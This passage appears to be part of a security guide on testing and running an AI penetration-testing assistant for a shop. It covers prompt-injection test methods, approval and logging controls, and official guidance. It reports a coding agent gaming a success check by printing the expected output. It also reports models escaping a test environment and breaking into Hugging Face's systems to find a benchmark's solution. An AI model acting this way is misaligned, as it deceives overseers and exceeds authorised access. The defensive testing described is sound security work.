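David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop can follow this rule when the assistant reads tickets, because that step needs no login. It can't follow the rule when the assistant tests staff pages, because the assistant then reads customers' text while using a staff login. The shop instead protects customers by testing those pages on a staging copy that contains no real customers.

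The staging copy still contains real source code. The worker's proxy should therefore allow connections only to the staging copy, and the team should install any outside tools before the test begins.

### Testing before use

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, recommend starting with a precise statement of what the system must achieve or avoid. In their example, an assistant in a security operations centre must never downgrade or close a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation. The shop's list might include "never change an account that the test didn't create" and "never report that an access check exists without trying to get past it". The paper offers only a method and an illustration, so it can't show that the method catches more problems. But writing the list settles what counts as a failure before a test produces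 a strange result.

The team can then test each source in the table:

1. Choose one task and give it to the assistant in the same words every time, so that only the planted text changes.
2. Plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a made-up word in the answer. Using a different word for each source reveals which source influenced the answer.
3. Replace it with a harmless version of an action the team fears, such as deleting a dummy account or contacting a web server that the team owns.
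4. Repeat every attempt, since the same text can work once and fail the next time.
5. Save the planted text, the answer, the tool calls, the network traffic and the versions of the model and software.
6. Remove the planted text afterwards, and repeat the tests whenever the model, system prompt or tools change.

Writing for the security company SpecterOps in June 2026, Guy reported that testing by hand took two to three minutes per attempt. Guy then had a coding agent write the planted texts, run the target, study the results and write new versions. One such campaign made 440 attempts in two to three hours.

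In that campaign, the harmless word appeared in 32 of the first 40 attempts, but the agent needed six batches of 40 to find enough texts that made the target contact a web server. Step 2 therefore shows only that a source can influence the answer. A team that skips step 3 won't know whether the same source can trigger an action, and a team that gives up after a few failures may wrongly conclude that it can't.

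Guy's coding agent also cheated on a test of command execution. The test counted as successful if the command's expected output appeared in the answer, so the agent wrote a text that just printed that output. Guy fixed this with stricter checks. The shop's team can avoid this mistake by checking the tool calls and the web server's log for the harmful action instead of searching the answer for a word.

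Formatting also mattered in Guy's document store, where one text worked when split into several blocks but failed as a single block. The team should submit its test tickets through the real support form, because pasting them straight into the model's input could give a different result.

The number of repetitions depends on how small a risk the team wants to detect. If a planted text fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 14 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for CAI's guardrails. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs

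$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

or 299 failures in a row. Software like Guy's could make that many attempts in about two hours. Even then, the result covers only one text in one place. Allahbakhsh and colleagues likewise warn that a test with no successful attack doesn't establish that the system is secure.

People can safely learn to write these tests in PortSwigger's practice labs. The learner plants text on a deliberately weak website that an AI scanner visits, and has to cause a real effect, such as getting an account deleted, not just an odd answer. Because the labs use a live model that responds unpredictably, people also learn to repeat an attempt before changing it. Completing the labs tells a team nothing about the shop's own assistant, which has a different model and different tools.

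Tests for hijacking don't show whether an attacker can hide a flaw from the assistant. To test this, the developers can put 20 known flaws into a separate copy of the shop and run the assistant with and without misleading text, such as a comment that the gateway already checks every order. Suppose it finds 14 flaws on average without the text and 9 with it. Of the 11 flaws it misses with the text, five are missed because of the deception and six would have been missed anyway. Those six matter just as much to the shop, since they would stay unfixed even if nobody tried to mislead the assistant.

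### Which actions need a person's approval?

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that the people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need approval. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

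For the shop, a short list would be enough:

- adding an address to the scope of the test
- using a login provider for the first time
- changing data that the test didn't create
- sending a report outside the team

Ordinary commands against the staging copy can run without approval. If a test runs 600 commands and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all takes five hours. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. This seems likely, but the joint guidance gives no figure for how many requests a person can review properly, so the team has to find its own limit. The team could occasionally insert harmless requests that break the rules and count how many the reviewers approve.

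There is better evidence that people trust a plausible result too easily. None of the 36 developers in the study by Li and colleagues noticed the distracting function when they reviewed code with Copilot's help. OWASP lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the risks for agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

The approver needs facts the model can't alter. Ordinary software should display the exact command with any encoded parts decoded, the machine it will contact, the account it will use, and the text the assistant read just before requesting the command. It should also reveal hidden text, such as the instructions Eykholt and colleagues put in a GitHub issue. The model's own explanation can appear separately, but it may just repeat the attacker's claims.

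A careful approver can still miss a good trap. A person with a minute to decide would probably have approved the staged password program that fooled almost every AI penetration tester. Approval is most useful when the danger is visible, as in a request to contact an unknown address. The team has to rely on the disposable worker for protection against hostile programs.

The joint guidance also suggests requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents may catch random mistakes, but agents that have read the same planted text may well make the same mistake. All six models in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues ran the staged programs in nearly every test, so a vote among them would rarely have stopped the programs from running.

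### Running the assistant every week

**Authorisation.** AWS makes its customers responsible for having permission to test every system their penetration test may affect. The staging copy may share a payment service or a mail server with other companies, so permission from the shop's owner may not be enough. The written authorisation should name the permitted addresses, dates, accounts and methods, and the person who can stop the test.

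The team should also check the scope during the test. IANS recommends confirming ownership again before every target and action, and stopping the agent if a DNS change or redirect would take it outside the authorised environment. This would have blocked the DNS trick that directed AWS Security Agent at a stranger's website. The emergency stop should cut off the worker's network connection directly, because a stop that depends on the model, or on software an attacker has taken over, may not work.

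**Accounts.** The team should create a new test account for each role before a run and delete it afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete. AWS's agent accepts either a stored username and password or a small program that supplies credentials, and a team could use the program to issue a new login for every run.

The orchestrator doesn't record what a hostile program does inside the worker, so the team also needs logs from the worker and the network. It should store these logs where the agent can't change them. The proxy's logs are the most reliable, because an attacker who controls the worker can falsify the worker's own logs.

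David C advises logging enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output, and investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to find wording that works. This is good advice for an office assistant, but a penetration test routinely produces failed calls. The shop's team will learn more from blocked connections to addresses outside the test's scope, which should be rare.

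AWS's agent once copied users' passwords into its findings, so a software filter should replace any secrets in a report before it leaves the orchestrator. The report needs to include only where the assistant found the password. A team can test the filter by putting a fake password in the staging database and searching the report for it. Filters can miss encoded secrets, as GitHub's did in the attack on Copilot's agent, so the team should also change any real password the assistant finds.

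**Checking findings.** A person should reproduce each serious finding from a different machine before the developers spend time on it. AWS's agent also does some checking itself, using fixed tests where possible and otherwise repeating the steps of the attack. It reports only findings rated high or medium confidence and hides unverified ones by default. This saves time, but an empty report from such a tool may mean that it detected a possible flaw and couldn't confirm it.

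A result of "nothing found" needs at least as much checking as a list of flaws. AWS doesn't guarantee that its agent will discover every important part of an application, but the logs list the addresses it found. The shop's developers can compare that list with the addresses defined in their source code. They can also plant one known flaw in a different part of the staging copy for each run. If the assistant misses it, they should treat the run as incomplete. Finding it shows only that the assistant was working on that part of the shop, so a person still needs to test payments and access to other customers' orders.

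### When the vendor doesn't announce a fix

Many security teams use software that checks their installed versions against published CVE identifiers, but this works badly for AI assistants. Anthropic, Google and GitHub had issued no advisories or CVE identifiers for Guan's attacks when the attacks became public. In the separate Gemini CLI case, a team that watched only for CVE identifiers would have learned of the flaw two months after Google's advisory.

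The shop's team therefore has to track fixes itself. It needs a list of the exact versions of the orchestrator, the worker's container, the workflow components, the skills and the model, if the vendor reveals it. Someone also has to read the release notes and security pages for each.

Automatic updates deliver fixes that the vendor never announced, but they can also introduce new flaws or a hostile release. Pinning every component to a known version avoids those risks but also misses the fixes. A reasonable compromise is to pin versions, check for new ones every week, and repeat the saved injection tests on each new version before deploying it. Hosted services can change without the customer installing anything, so the team should run the same tests on them regularly.

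IANS advises the vendor and customer to agree in writing, before deployment, who is responsible for what. If a hijacked agent runs an unauthorised test, it may appear to come from the customer's own cloud account, so the customer may be the first to have to explain it. The agreement could also require the vendor to tell customers about security fixes directly, though a small shop may not have enough influence to get this.

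### What official and professional guidance asks for

According to SC Media, OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications recommends giving a model narrow access through ordinary application code and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) replaced that list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the top three risks are now prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs.

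The new edition advises designers to assume that injected instructions will eventually get through, and to limit what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) adds that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks only by recorded incidents. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but undetected attacks would also keep the count low.

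Misinformation, which includes a model's ordinary mistakes, ranks seventh on the list but is one of the most common risks in the incident records. The shop should therefore expect the assistant to give wrong answers even when no one is attacking it, and the test with 20 known flaws measures those errors too.

OWASP's separate list for agents adds a principle called "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Under least privilege, the team would give the shop's assistant a customer login instead of an administrator's. Under least agency, they would also consider whether the assistant needs to choose its own targets or could work through a developer's list.

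In an article for the UK National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection, and suggests not using an LLM where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The Centre's joint guidance of May 2026 recommends starting with limited access, increasing it gradually, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of that guidance would rule out an AI penetration tester on the live shop. The staging copy comes much closer to meeting it, although the assistant still reads private source code.

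The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing "overlays", sets of security controls for particular uses of AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* includes single agents and groups of agents among the planned uses. But the outline that was open for comment until February 13, 2026 covered predictive AI, so it offers little help with an AI scanner. In January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents (CAISI, 2026), which suggests that official standards for agents were still at an early stage.

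None of these documents is binding on the shop by itself.

| Source of the rule | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | No, unless a contract requires them |
| The joint guidance and David C's article | No; both give recommendations |
| NIST's overlays | No; NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few suggestions as they like |
| AWS's acceptable use policy | Yes, for customers who use AWS Security Agent |
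| Laws against unauthorised access to computers | Yes, with or without AI |

US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that the overlays adapt. For a private company, the last legal duty in the table probably matters most in daily work, and written authorisation is the best evidence that the company has met it.

### Is the benefit worth the risk?

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype a benchmark designed to measure their maximum hacking ability, with the usual safeguards off. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted internally, which helped them reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the benchmark's solution.

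This is strong evidence that current models can find serious, previously unknown flaws. But it is only one case, so the shop can't use it to estimate how many flaws a weekly scan will find or miss. The same test also illustrates the risk. The models left their test environment because doing so helped with the task, not because an attacker had hijacked them. The software around an agent can itself contain the flaw that lets it out, so the shop's proxy needs prompt security updates, and a second network rule should block the worker if the proxy fails.

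The team can measure the benefit for itself by counting the serious flaws that the assistant finds and its existing scanners and reviewers miss. Suppose the assistant finds one such flaw a year, which would otherwise have cost the shop $20,000. Suppose also that one run in 500 ends in a hijack, and that cleaning up costs $5,000 on the staging copy and $500,000 on the live shop. With 52 runs a year, the expected annual loss from hijacking is

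$$\frac{52}{500} \times \$5{,}000 = \$520 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{52}{500} \times \$500{,}000 = \$52{,}000$$

All these amounts are guesses, and they leave out the subscription, the hours people spend checking results and the cost of a false "nothing found". But with these numbers, the assistant would be a good investment on the staging copy and a bad one on the live shop.
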